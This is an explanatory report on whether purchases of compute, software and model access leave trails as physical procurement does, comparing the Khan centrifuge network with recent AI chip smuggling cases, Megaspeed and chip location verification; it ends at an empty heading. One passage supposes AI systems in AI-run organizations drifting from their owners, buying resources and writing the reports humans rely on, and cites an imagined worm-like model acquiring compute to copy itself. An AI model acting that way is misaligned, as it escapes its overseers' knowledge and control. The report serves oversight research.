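# Whether buying computing power and digital services can be detected the way buying physical goods can

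## Why buying physical goods leaves a trail

Covert procurement means buying goods while hiding their purpose or who will use them. Governments that wanted nuclear weapons have done it since the 1970s. Other governments have sometimes caught them, because a machine part has to leave a factory, travel by ship or truck, cross a border and arrive at a building, and someone other than the buyer makes a record at each stage. Rented computing power, downloaded software and paid access to an AI model move over networks instead, and it is much less clear what trail buying them leaves. The difference matters most for AI-run organizations, meaning firms, agencies or other bodies in which AI systems make most operating decisions, including what to buy.

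A physical purchase passes through roughly seven steps. The steps most useful to an investigator are chokepoints, which a buyer can hardly avoid and where someone can see, record or refuse the purchase.

| Step | What it records | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|
| Maker | Who is able to produce the item, and who has asked for it | The manufacturer and its own suppliers |
| Order | Item, quantity, price, drawings, payment | The seller, and a bank if the money went through one |
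| Export declaration | Description and value of the goods, and the party due to receive them | Customs in the exporting country |
| Carrier | Cargo list, container numbers, route | The shipping company |
| Border | Date of crossing, result of any search | Customs and port authorities on the way |
| Delivery address | Who took the goods, and where | The seller, the carrier and the recipient |
| The object | Material, markings, residues, number of pieces | Whoever has it, and any inspector with a right to enter |

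### The parts on the BBC China

A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the isotope that reactors and bombs need. By the late 1990s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a leading scientist in Pakistan's centrifuge program, was selling the technology abroad through a network like the one that had bought it for Pakistan. Libya wanted a complete plant of 10,000 centrifuges, so Khan had to buy or machine about a million parts, according to *AQ Khan Redux?*, Daniel Salisbury's 2023 commentary for the British defence institute RUSI.

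Few companies make specialist nuclear equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites a count of 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use goods (goods with civil and military uses) overseen by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states. Khan's middlemen instead went to a general machine shop, Scomi Precision Engineering (SCOPE) in Shah Alam, Malaysia. Its permanent staff of about 30 thought they were making oil and gas parts. According to a press release from Malaysia's Inspector General of Police (2004), the job was a single order worth about 13 million ringgit for 14 types of component, sent in four consignments between December 2002 and August 2003. SCOPE could make casings and flanges but lacked the know-how to make the rotating parts that a centrifuge needs to work.

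The order left the sellers with many documents. SCOPE had bought 300 tonnes of aluminium from the Singapore subsidiary of Bikar, a German metal firm, and the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Selection of Internal Bikar Metal Asia Invoices, Delivery Notices, and Facsimiles* (2010) reproduces some of the surviving paperwork. The order's digital records were less well preserved. Urs Tinner, a Swiss consultant whom the network had placed in the factory, took back each drawing when a part was finished, erased the copies on SCOPE's computers, and apparently left in October 2003 with a hard disk and his own personnel file. Payments can also go unrecorded. B.S.A. Tahir, the Dubai businessman who placed the order, told the police that Iran had paid for an earlier delivery with about $3 million in cash, delivered in two briefcases.

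An export declaration is reliable only if the person filling it in is truthful, and it triggers nothing unless the law lists the item. Malaysian law did not control these parts, so even a truthful form would have raised no alarm. OODA Loop's *A Tale of Nuclear Proliferation*, a brief on the investigation, says someone relabeled the cargo "used machinery" in Dubai, where it changed ships. But according to US officials cited in HeraldNet's *Parts interception may have forced Libya's hand*, the ship's manifest did not list the cargo at all. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but in either case the paperwork was useful only to someone who could compare it with the contents of the containers.

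The carrier made that comparison possible. DW's *German Ship Seized with Uranium-Making Parts for Libya* reports that after US and British intelligence learned of the shipment, German authorities were told and the German shipping company was contacted. A US Navy ship then escorted the BBC China to the Italian port of Taranto. By one account that RUSI repeats, US and Italian authorities there gave the captain the numbers of the containers to unload. Five were unloaded, but officials of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, told Arms Control Today that another container of centrifuge parts on the ship "escaped the attention" of the searchers. It reached Libya in March 2004, and the outside world learned of it because Libya disclosed the delivery, as Business Recorder reported.

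The delivery addresses led only as far as Dubai. SCOPE sent its four consignments to Aryash Trading Company. An earlier packing list named one Dubai company, and Tinner redirected the goods to another. None of these companies was the end user, the party that uses the goods, and the Malaysian police found no document connecting SCOPE with Libya. An end-use check should close this gap. Officials visit or make inquiries to confirm that a controlled good's location and use match the paperwork.

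The objects themselves were also part of the trail. The wooden boxes still carried SCOPE's logo, and they held 2,208 casings, 2,208 molecular pumps and 2,208 crash rings, apparently sets for the same batch of machines. But Malaysian nuclear experts who were shown photographs by the police could not say that the parts belonged to a centrifuge. The parts might have fitted many industrial or household devices, and only someone who already knew about the network could tell what they were for.

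Objects also last, so inspectors can check old purchases against them. After Libya gave up its weapons program in December 2003, IAEA inspectors went back over purchases from decades earlier. Libya had imported uranium ore concentrate between 1978 and 1981, and the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement of the Socialist People's Libyan Arab Jamahiriya* (May 2004) records that the producers' documents confirmed the total. That July, inspectors counted 6,367 drums of the concentrate, exactly as declared, according to the IAEA's follow-up report of August 2004. Other purchases had no surviving invoices or shipping papers, but the material itself still provided evidence. Analysis showed that some bottles labeled as non-nuclear compounds held depleted uranium, and traces of enriched uranium on centrifuge parts gave inspectors a lead on where the parts had come from.

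None of this started the case, because Western intelligence services already had informers inside Khan's network before the ship sailed. According to RUSI, the seizure gave the US and Britain tangible proof that they could show Libya without exposing some of the sources behind it. Physical goods are easier to catch in the sense that once investigators know where to look, they can stop a shipment, open it and count what is inside.

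### Drift, and why outsiders might watch purchases

An AI-run organization can have human owners, directors or ministers formally in charge. The worry is that it could gradually drift from what they want or know about, without anyone ordering it to. AI systems that choose suppliers, set budgets and write the monthly reports may change the organization a little at a time, and the humans may learn about its activities mainly from documents that the same systems produced.

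Regulators, auditors and lenders see little of what happens inside a firm, but the supplier also records each purchase. Suppose a small logistics firm with steady business triples the computing power it rents, or starts paying remote workers for jobs that none of its managers can explain. Outsiders could find the mismatch in the supplier's records without interpreting the AI systems' reasoning. They could not tell from those records whether a human had wanted the purchase, and plenty of firms buy odd things for good reasons.

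In a footnote to *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) imagine an AI model that behaves like a computer worm and tries to acquire more computing power, for instance to copy itself. They want suppliers to make sure that whoever gets access is a legitimate legal entity. That check would stop a program with no legal identity, but not a properly registered company run by AI systems.

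Such an organization would mostly buy the following:

- compute, that is, computing power, owned or rented, to train or run AI systems;
- software, as a download or a subscription;
- access to other companies' AI models, usually API access, in which the customer sends requests to the provider's servers;
- human labor, much of it remote, for tasks that still need a person;
- electricity and buildings, either directly or as part of the price of rented compute.

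Chips and building equipment arrive in crates. Most of the rest never does.

### Three answers

One answer is that digital purchases have no counterpart to customs. A file crosses a border without a carrier, and copying it costs almost nothing, so there is no shipment to stop or stock to count. The US government tried in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm and failed. Renting computing power also avoids customs, because the customer uses chips in someone else's data center over a network and receives no hardware. When Egan and Heim wrote in 2023, US export controls did not restrict this kind of remote access.

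The nuclear comparison strengthens this answer. Khan sold Libya drawings as well as parts, but the drawings were not enough, and much of the equipment barely left its packing crates because Libya lacked people who could use it. A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Sastry and colleagues point out that nuclear proliferation has no obvious parallel to the release of such a file, because a person with moderate expertise can use it without paying for the enormous computation that produced it. The drawings Libya bought depended on the physical equipment, whereas the file may be most of what a buyer of AI wants.

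A second answer is that digital services depend on physical hardware. Rented computing time, subscriptions and requests to a model all run on chips that someone made and shipped to an address. Those chips sit in a building that draws electricity. On this view, buying digital services still leaves a physical trail, but it leads to the company that owns the machines, and smugglers of AI chips have to move physical goods across borders. Sastry and colleagues make the fullest case for this view, claiming that compute is detectable, excludable, quantifiable and the product of a concentrated supply chain.

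Large clusters of AI chips are *detectable* because of their scale. A standard system of eight Nvidia H100 chips draws 10.2 kilowatts, so a cluster of 20,000 chips needs more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, storage or networking. Such facilities can cover several football fields, go through a complex process to get permits and power, and are usually visible in satellite images. Some could be underground or inside another industrial site, as the paper acknowledges. Finding a data center also does not reveal which models it hosts.

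*Excludable* means that whoever holds a chip can keep other people from using it, most simply by unplugging it. A chip also has finite capacity, so whatever one user takes up is unavailable to others. Published data and algorithms are neither excludable nor limited in this way.

*Quantifiable* means that an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and the bandwidth of the links between them. Human talent is harder to quantify because there is no good unit for it.

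The *concentrated supply chain* is the most striking of the four. In early 2024, TSMC of Taiwan manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depended on lithography machines that only ASML of the Netherlands made. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for designing data-center graphics chips. By comparison, the nuclear goods with the fewest makers had six.

Sastry and colleagues rate compute high on all four properties and a trained model low on detectability and quantifiability, so they would monitor the chips. They do not claim that the uranium comparison is exact. Chips emit no radiation, for example, which makes them harder to detect with a port scanner. They also expect the method to become less effective as hardware and software improve and a given level of AI capability requires fewer and cheaper chips.

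The counterpart to a customs form is the service provider's own record, which may be more complete than any such form. A customs form describes a shipment once, on the day it leaves. A cloud company bills by the chip-hour, so it knows how much compute each customer has used and can convert the hours into a total number of operations. It also generally knows how the chips are wired together, because the customer specifies this in the order, and Egan and Heim note that such details tend to differ with the purpose. The provider can also cut off access at any moment, whereas an exported chip cannot be recalled. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) gives compute providers four roles: to secure the infrastructure, keep records, verify what customers do and enforce rules. The same reasoning applies to model access and online software, because each request goes through the seller's servers.

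These records are private, though. Customs officers work for the state, but cloud billing records belong to the company, and outsiders can see them only if the company agrees or a law compels it to share them. Some providers sell "confidential" computing, which is meant to make it technically impossible for them to see a customer's data. A buyer can also split a large project among several suppliers so that each sees only a harmless fragment, and US antitrust law may restrict the suppliers from sharing information with each other. Even when records exist, it can take years before they are useful to outsiders, as happened in banking. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty, reports rose sharply, as did customers' efforts to avoid being reported.

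## Smuggled AI servers

Advanced AI chips are the most likely physical chokepoint left for a buyer who otherwise needs only online services. The United States has restricted exports of these chips to China since October 2022. US prosecutors have since described several alleged smuggling schemes in enough detail to compare them with the purchase of centrifuge parts.

All of these cases concern where the chips went. They show how well outsiders with legal powers and a strong motive can track the hardware. But an AI-run organization in a permitted country could buy the same servers legally, so the cases cannot show whether anyone would notice that it had drifted.

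### Few makers, many sellers

The dominance of Nvidia, TSMC and ASML that Sastry and colleagues describe is hard to break. Designing a competitive chip takes years of engineering, and a newcomer also has to win over customers whose software runs on Nvidia's programming tools. Making the chip requires a factory that costs tens of billions of dollars and uses ASML machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. The processor must then be mounted beside stacks of very fast memory, on a shared base with thousands of tiny connections. TSMC also does most of this packaging, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of the memory.

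Because so few firms are involved, governments know which ones to pressure. The Match Act, a bill in the US Congress, would compel US allies to stop selling chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

After packaging, the number of firms grows quickly. Server makers mount the chips, often eight to a machine, in the computers that fill data centers. Resellers, logistics companies and data-center operators then handle the servers. The alleged smuggling began at this stage, where the supply chain is no longer concentrated.

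### The warehouse of dummy servers

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in New York charged three men with conspiring to send AI servers to China without a license. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, director and senior vice president of Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang worked in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors describe as a "fixer". In *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026), the company confirmed its ties to all three and noted that it is not a defendant.

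The US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* describes the route that prosecutors allege the servers took to China. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", to order servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in the region. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. False records made it look to Super Micro's compliance staff as if Company-1 was the end user.

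According to the Justice Department, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025, though commentators often treat that sum as the value smuggled. The department's firmest figure for servers that went to China is at least $510 million worth between late April and mid-May 2025.

Super Micro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers when it audited the buyer in August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China. The group allegedly prepared some of the same replicas for an inspection by the US Commerce Department. A surveillance recording from December 18, 2025, the day before the inspection, shows Sun and others loosening serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moving them. Sun then allegedly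 answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

Counting the centrifuge parts on the BBC China worked because the parts were real. If servers are replaced with replicas that carry the right stickers, counting them reveals very little. Switching on a random sample would have been a better test, since a dummy cannot compute anything.

The Justice Department's announcement describes the audit, the inspection, the camera footage and the defendants' encrypted messages, but it does not explain what first exposed the alleged scheme. The audit probably did not, because the dummies apparently passed it. Commerce officials may already have suspected Company-1 when they arranged their visit, or the visit may have been a routine end-use check.

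Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*) to three counts of conspiracy and one of obstruction of justice (The Vanguard USA, *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case*). His plea agreement requires him to testify if prosecutors ask, and a judge is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. His trial has slipped from November 2026 into 2027. Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*, gave March as the new date, but EconoTimes later listed a court date of May 3. Chang remains at large.

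Other governments have had trouble getting the same records. Singapore's Home Affairs Ministry complained in November 2026 that Super Micro had given only limited cooperation to the ministry's investigation of server purchases. The company disputes this, according to Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion*.

### A brand that did not exist

Operation Gatekeeper, a federal investigation based in Houston, concerned Nvidia H100 and H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor most used for AI. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of these GPUs between October 2024 and May 2025. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. They allegedly received more than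 $50 million in wire transfers that originated in China. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at a sentencing hearing set for February 2026.

Prosecutors also charged Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who runs the US subsidiary of a Beijing IT firm. The charges are still allegations. Straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for someone else, allegedly claimed that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries where exports needed no license. At several US warehouses, Gong's workers allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with ones naming SANDKYAN, a company that does not exist. The export papers allegedly described the goods as generic computer parts, much as someone in Dubai had reportedly relabeled Khan's centrifuge components as used machinery.

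Yuan allegedly recruited inspectors for the relabeled chips and agreed that they should not mention China. After federal officers detained some equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. So officers caught some of the goods in transit while the group was still active, and the government seized more than $50 million worth of chips in all. The Justice Department does not identify the original lead, which could have been a suspicious payment, a false description on a customs form, the detained goods or an informer. The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2025) against Gong, sworn by a Commerce Department agent, dates the alleged conspiracy to November 2023. Officers arrested Gong two years later.

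This chokepoint also depends on the law at the time. The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) points out that officials revealed Gatekeeper on the same day in December 2025 that President Trump announced Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. Nvidia has since stopped selling licensed H200s there, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*.

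### The order from Thailand

In a third case the sellers became suspicious before any servers had shipped. Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English allegedly began planning in May 2023 to buy servers through Thai companies and send them on to China. That October English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million from a Californian hardware company, and 600 of them contained chips that needed a license for China. The US Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle* describes what happened next:

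1. English signed a certificate that the servers were not bound for China or any other country under the stricter export rules.
2. In January 2024 he transferred over $20 million as part payment.
3. Before a compliance review, he asked the seller to add Zheng and Kelly to an email thread. The seller replied that Zheng's company was based in China, and that it was "odd" to see nobody from the Thai company among the recipients.
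4. In February the maker of the chips tried to verify the end user in Thailand and failed.
5. The sale never went through. In April 2024 English tried to order another 500 servers in the name of a second Thai company, and that deal failed too.

The email exchange is the earliest sign of suspicion in the prosecutors' account, but they do not explain how the government learned of the matter. Investigators later obtained the group's text messages. When Kelly drafted a pitch to potential partners that mentioned customers in China, Zheng allegedly texted back within half an hour, "DO NOT MENTION ANYTHING ABOUT CHINA."

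Zheng, Kelly and English faced criminal complaints in March 2026, about two years after the second order. The government then had until June to decide on formal charges, according to *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026). All three men are presumed innocent.

In this case a know-your-customer (KYC) check, in which a supplier establishes who its customer is and who controls it, appears to have worked. It depended on people at two companies who wanted a true answer and were willing to lose a large sale. In the Super Micro case, by contrast, prosecutors accuse one of the seller's senior executives of helping to deceive its compliance team. Suppliers' records about an AI-run organization would likewise be reliable only to the extent that the suppliers were independent of it.

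A registered AI-run company that wanted servers for its own data center could also pass such a check honestly, because it would be the end user.

### How much gets through

Two more cases help show the usual delay between shipment and charges. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) concerns the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian firm. In Florida, prosecutors alleged that a sham property company, Janford Realtor, bought chips for China.

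| Case | When the goods allegedly moved | Amount | When charges became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion bought, at least $510 million of it sent to China in a few weeks | March 2026 |
| Gatekeeper | October 2024–May 2025 | At least $160 million, including attempts | December 2025 |
| Earthmade | 2023–2024 | More than $300 million | October 2026 |
| Janford | October 2024–January 2025 | 400 Nvidia A100 chips | November 2025 |

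Earthmade's owner allegedly sent servers to Malaysia and Singapore with papers that named permissible users, according to Tom's Hardware's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*. Shipments to those countries did not need a license then, so the forms did not alert US border officials. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced that advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

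Janford is the more useful example for spotting an organization that has drifted from its stated purpose. Prosecutors said it had never completed a property deal, yet it was buying AI chips. A supplier could have noticed that mismatch without knowing anything about China.

Nobody has a reliable total for smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Any such estimate has to extrapolate from known cases, press reports and market evidence.

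The court cases allow a rough check on the CNAS range. The servers in the Thai order cost about $227,000 each. At that price, the $510 million of servers allegedly sent to China in a few weeks of 2025 would amount to about 2,250 servers, or 18,000 chips at eight per server. Newer models cost more, but even at double the price, the total would be about 9,000 chips. That would put this one alleged scheme close to the lowest CNAS figure for all of 2024, so the bottom of the range looks too low unless smuggling grew very sharply between the two years.

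Nvidia told MIT Technology Review that the diversion found so far was insignificant, "a drop in the ocean" compared with the computing capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Even if this is right about China's total, a single organization would need less than a country, and a few thousand chips are enough for a large cluster.

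Jack Burnham, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), sees the cases as a warning. In CyberScoop's *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, he contrasts the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case with the $122 million the federal government spent on policing export controls in 2025. He also notes that the law stops chips from leaving the country but lets Chinese firms buy them in the United States, so investigators often have to wait for an export before they can act. The administration has since requested $450 million for 2027, which Gerut reports would double the workforce.

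Burnham's earlier brief for FDD, *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026), calls the Super Micro affair a clear failure of industry self-policing. The Thai case, which became public five days later, suggests that this verdict is too broad. Two companies asked questions that apparently prevented a $170 million sale, and agents did not have to track a shipment.

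Prosecutors have reconstructed purchases, payments and routes in detail, so chips do leave a trail. But they did most of this work after the hardware had gone. A US court cannot seize a smuggled chip in China, and the chip will keep working for years. The published cases are also a biased sample, since they exclude any scheme that left no trace. They support the claim that investigators can trace chips once they have a reason to look, but they are much weaker evidence that anyone will notice smuggling in time to stop it.

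### Locating a chip by its delay

Location verification is meant to shorten that delay by querying the chip directly. A server at a known location sends the chip a random number over the internet. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took.

The elapsed time sets a limit on the distance, because no signal can outrun light. In optical fiber a signal covers about 200,000 kilometers per second. If the speed is *v* and the round trip takes time *t*, the distance *d* must satisfy

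*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

so each millisecond of delay allows at most 100 kilometers. Suppose that a server in Singapore gets the signed answer after 10 milliseconds. The chip is then no more than 1,000 kilometers away. Even a signal that moved at the full speed of light would allow only 1,500, and China's Hainan island is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore. The chip cannot be there or on the Chinese mainland.

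A smuggler can add delay but cannot remove it. A relay computer in Singapore would not help, because it lacks the key and has to forward the number to the real chip. The method can still fail to clear an honest owner, because cable detours and network equipment also add delay. A chip in Malaysia might take 40 milliseconds to answer, which would show only that it is within 4,000 kilometers of the server, an area that includes much of China. Using several servers close to the expected site can narrow this down. TechSpot reports that Tim Fist, a former engineer, believes the method can establish which country a chip is in.

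The scheme fails if someone extracts the secret key, because a computer in Singapore could then answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A chip that never connects to the internet sends no answer, so an inspector has to follow up, but the missing answer at least shows which chips to check. The scheme also guards against decoys, because a cardboard box with a serial number on it cannot produce the signature.

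Supporters point to demonstrations on Nvidia's H100. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for a legal requirement, argues that working prototypes exist and that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use. A trial on some chips does not show that the method would work across hundreds of data centers whose owners don't cooperate. The Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026.

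Nvidia's engineers may be less doubtful. Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who has designed chips, said that company representatives had told him "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. Nvidia also fears that tracking would make foreign customers trust it less, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

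### The Chip Security Act

Foster cosponsors the Chip Security Act, which eight lawmakers introduced in the House in May 2025, as Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, but Congress had not yet passed the package. Eastland notes that Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

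The act would direct the Commerce Department to require a security mechanism on advanced chips sent abroad. Under the version a House committee approved in March 2026, the department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and permitted methods would include a timed signal and periodic audits at the buyer's premises. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners could otherwise move things before the auditors arrive. Rehman is a blogger who claims no legal expertise, but the Super Micro case supports the objection, since the alleged stickering took place the day before an inspection the group knew was coming. A signed signal would have been much harder to fake. It may also be cheaper. According to Infobae, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded in September 2026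 that signals were the least expensive option.

At the end of November 2026, without waiting for the law, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Eastland writes that the software can track the location of processors for US government audits.

The act would let officials find a diverted chip but not switch it off. Foster plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require each advanced chip to verify a license before connecting. Neither measure would show who is using a chip that stays at its approved address, which is the problem with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips.

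## Megaspeed, a cloud company whose chips could be counted but whose users could not

Megaspeed International rents out computing power from data centers in Malaysia and Indonesia. It became a separate company in 2023, when 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud-computing company partly owned by the Chinese central government, split off its Singapore business. Nvidia approved the new firm as a partner within four days, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. A human resources manager at its Singapore office says in The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025) that most of its clients are Chinese.

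US law did not necessarily forbid renting chips to those clients, as long as the hardware stayed outside China and Megaspeed was not acting on behalf of a Chinese company. Investigators therefore had to establish where the chips were and who Megaspeed was running them for. Outsiders have learned a good deal about the chips but very little about who uses them.

### Customs entries, land and power

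Customs entries gave outsiders their best view of Megaspeed's chips. Data firms such as ImportGenius collect these entries, and The New York Times used them to find more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology, worth nearly $2 billion in total, to Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, between June 2024 and June 2025. One entry, dated June 27, 2024, covers servers with Nvidia H800 chips flown from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur. It lists their value ($25,416,423), the names and addresses of the exporter and importer, and the transport document number.

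Reporters then followed up the names. The exporter, Aivres Systems of San Jose, is the US subsidiary of Inspur, a Chinese firm that the US government blacklisted in 2023 for supporting China's military. Aivres could still buy Nvidia chips freely because it is a Californian company. The importer's address was a run-down storefront outside Kuala Lumpur with a construction company's sign above it. Speedmatrix also had an office in a shopping mall in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore. An administrator there told reporters that she had no contact with her bosses and that it was "not clear" what the company did.

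Nvidia's compliance team had also looked into Megaspeed and concluded that its owner was a company based outside China and that it had no Chinese shareholders. On paper this may well be right. The registered owner is a shell company belonging to Megaspeed's director, James Tan, and its address is an accounting firm whose employees did not know how to reach him. An AI-run company could likewise be registered to a real person who takes no visible part in the business.

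Bloomberg searched more widely, using Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from another data firm. It counted at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing 136,000 GPUs between Megaspeed's launch and November 2025, according to Cryptopolitan's summary, *Megaspeed's Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns* (2025). More than half of the hardware was from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which nobody may ship to China without a US license. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before May 15, 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia, later scrapped by the Trump administration, was due to start.

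These searches work only if the forms describe the goods specifically. Tom's Hardware's *Massive 366% chip shipment surge to Malaysia* points out that heading 8471 of the international customs code covers everything from cheap laptops to the most expensive AI servers. The June 2024 entry was easy to recognize because whoever filled it in typed "H800" in the product description.

Two other records came from companies with no role in the chip trade. One was Crescendo Corp, a developer that must disclose important business events because it is listed on the Malaysian stock exchange. On August 27, 2026, it disclosed that MSFusion, which it describes as a Megaspeed subsidiary, had failed to pay it 225.9 million ringgit for 52.54 acres in Johor and had 14 days to pay. On September 9, Crescendo announced that it had received the money, with interest. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into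 Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* notes that the announcement did not identify the source of the funds. An outsider could learn from these filings where Megaspeed planned to build and that it was late with a very large payment.

The other was a statement that Bridge Data Centres, a data-center operator, made to its lenders in February 2026 and Bloomberg reported in April. It said that 68.4 megawatts at one of its Malaysian sites, previously set aside for Megaspeed, had gone to another cloud provider, Zenlayer. At 10.2 kilowatts for eight H100 chips, 68.4 megawatts would power at most about 54,000 chips, and fewer with cooling. Megaspeed had evidently given up or lost room for a large part of its fleet. It might have moved the chips to another building, stored them or never taken delivery, and the megawatt figure is consistent with all three.

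In September 2024 an official from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, also visited Megaspeed's data center at Sedenak Tech Park in Johor because of suspicions about the size of its purchases. Some of the Nvidia equipment was still in boxes, which worried officials because some companies show inspectors the goods and later ship them elsewhere. But a data center that was still installing equipment would also have unopened boxes, so the visit was largely inconclusive.

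### From the first inquiry to the blacklist

The Commerce and Justice departments gave part of the official chronology in a joint statement in November 2026, reported in The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Information about the deliveries after June 2025 comes from journalists' analysis of customs data, including Reuters' findings in CNA's *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces banned Nvidia chips reportedly in China to Malaysian customer*.

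| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an inquiry; in September an official sees boxed equipment in Johor |
| May 2025 | The department asks Nvidia for records of its sales to Megaspeed |
| June 2025 | Nvidia puts Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list; US agents and Singapore law enforcement check Megaspeed on site |
| Late July 2025 | Malaysian customs records no longer show deliveries of advanced Nvidia chips |
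| November 2025 | Another batch of Blackwell chips arrives, by Bloomberg's count |
| 2026 | Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary is still importing Nvidia hardware, according to records Reuters reviewed |
| November 23, 2026 | The Commerce Department puts Megaspeed and six linked companies on its trade blacklist |

The customs findings for the second half of 2025 probably don't conflict, because the New York Times found that deliveries had stopped in Malaysian records, whereas Bloomberg and Reuters also had data from Indonesia. Nvidia's no-sell list did not cut Megaspeed off. Nvidia mostly sells through other firms, and the suppliers of Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary included a unit of Gigabyte, a Taiwanese server maker. A chip designer's refusal to sell does much less to stop a buyer if firms farther down the supply chain can still fill the order.

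Nvidia had grounds for suspicion by then. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, 2026, that its general counsel had listed Megaspeed after the company's staff were unable to carry out some inspections of shipments. Yet in November 2025, five months after the listing, Huang had told Bloomberg that Nvidia had found "no diversion" of its chips to China. Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony* records that several senators challenged him on this. Huang replied that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed was diverting chips.

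The US government acted 17 months after Nvidia did, adding Megaspeed to its blacklist, the Entity List. Listed companies need a license to obtain US exports, and officials will probably refuse one, according to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, noticed that Megaspeed's listing lacks a footnote that normally extends such bans to foreign-made goods containing US technology. This could matter a great deal, since Nvidia's best chips come from Taiwan. BIS rejects his reading, saying in Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban* that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is now unlawful wherever the chip was made, because older rules already cover all such chips.

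### Whether the chips went on to China

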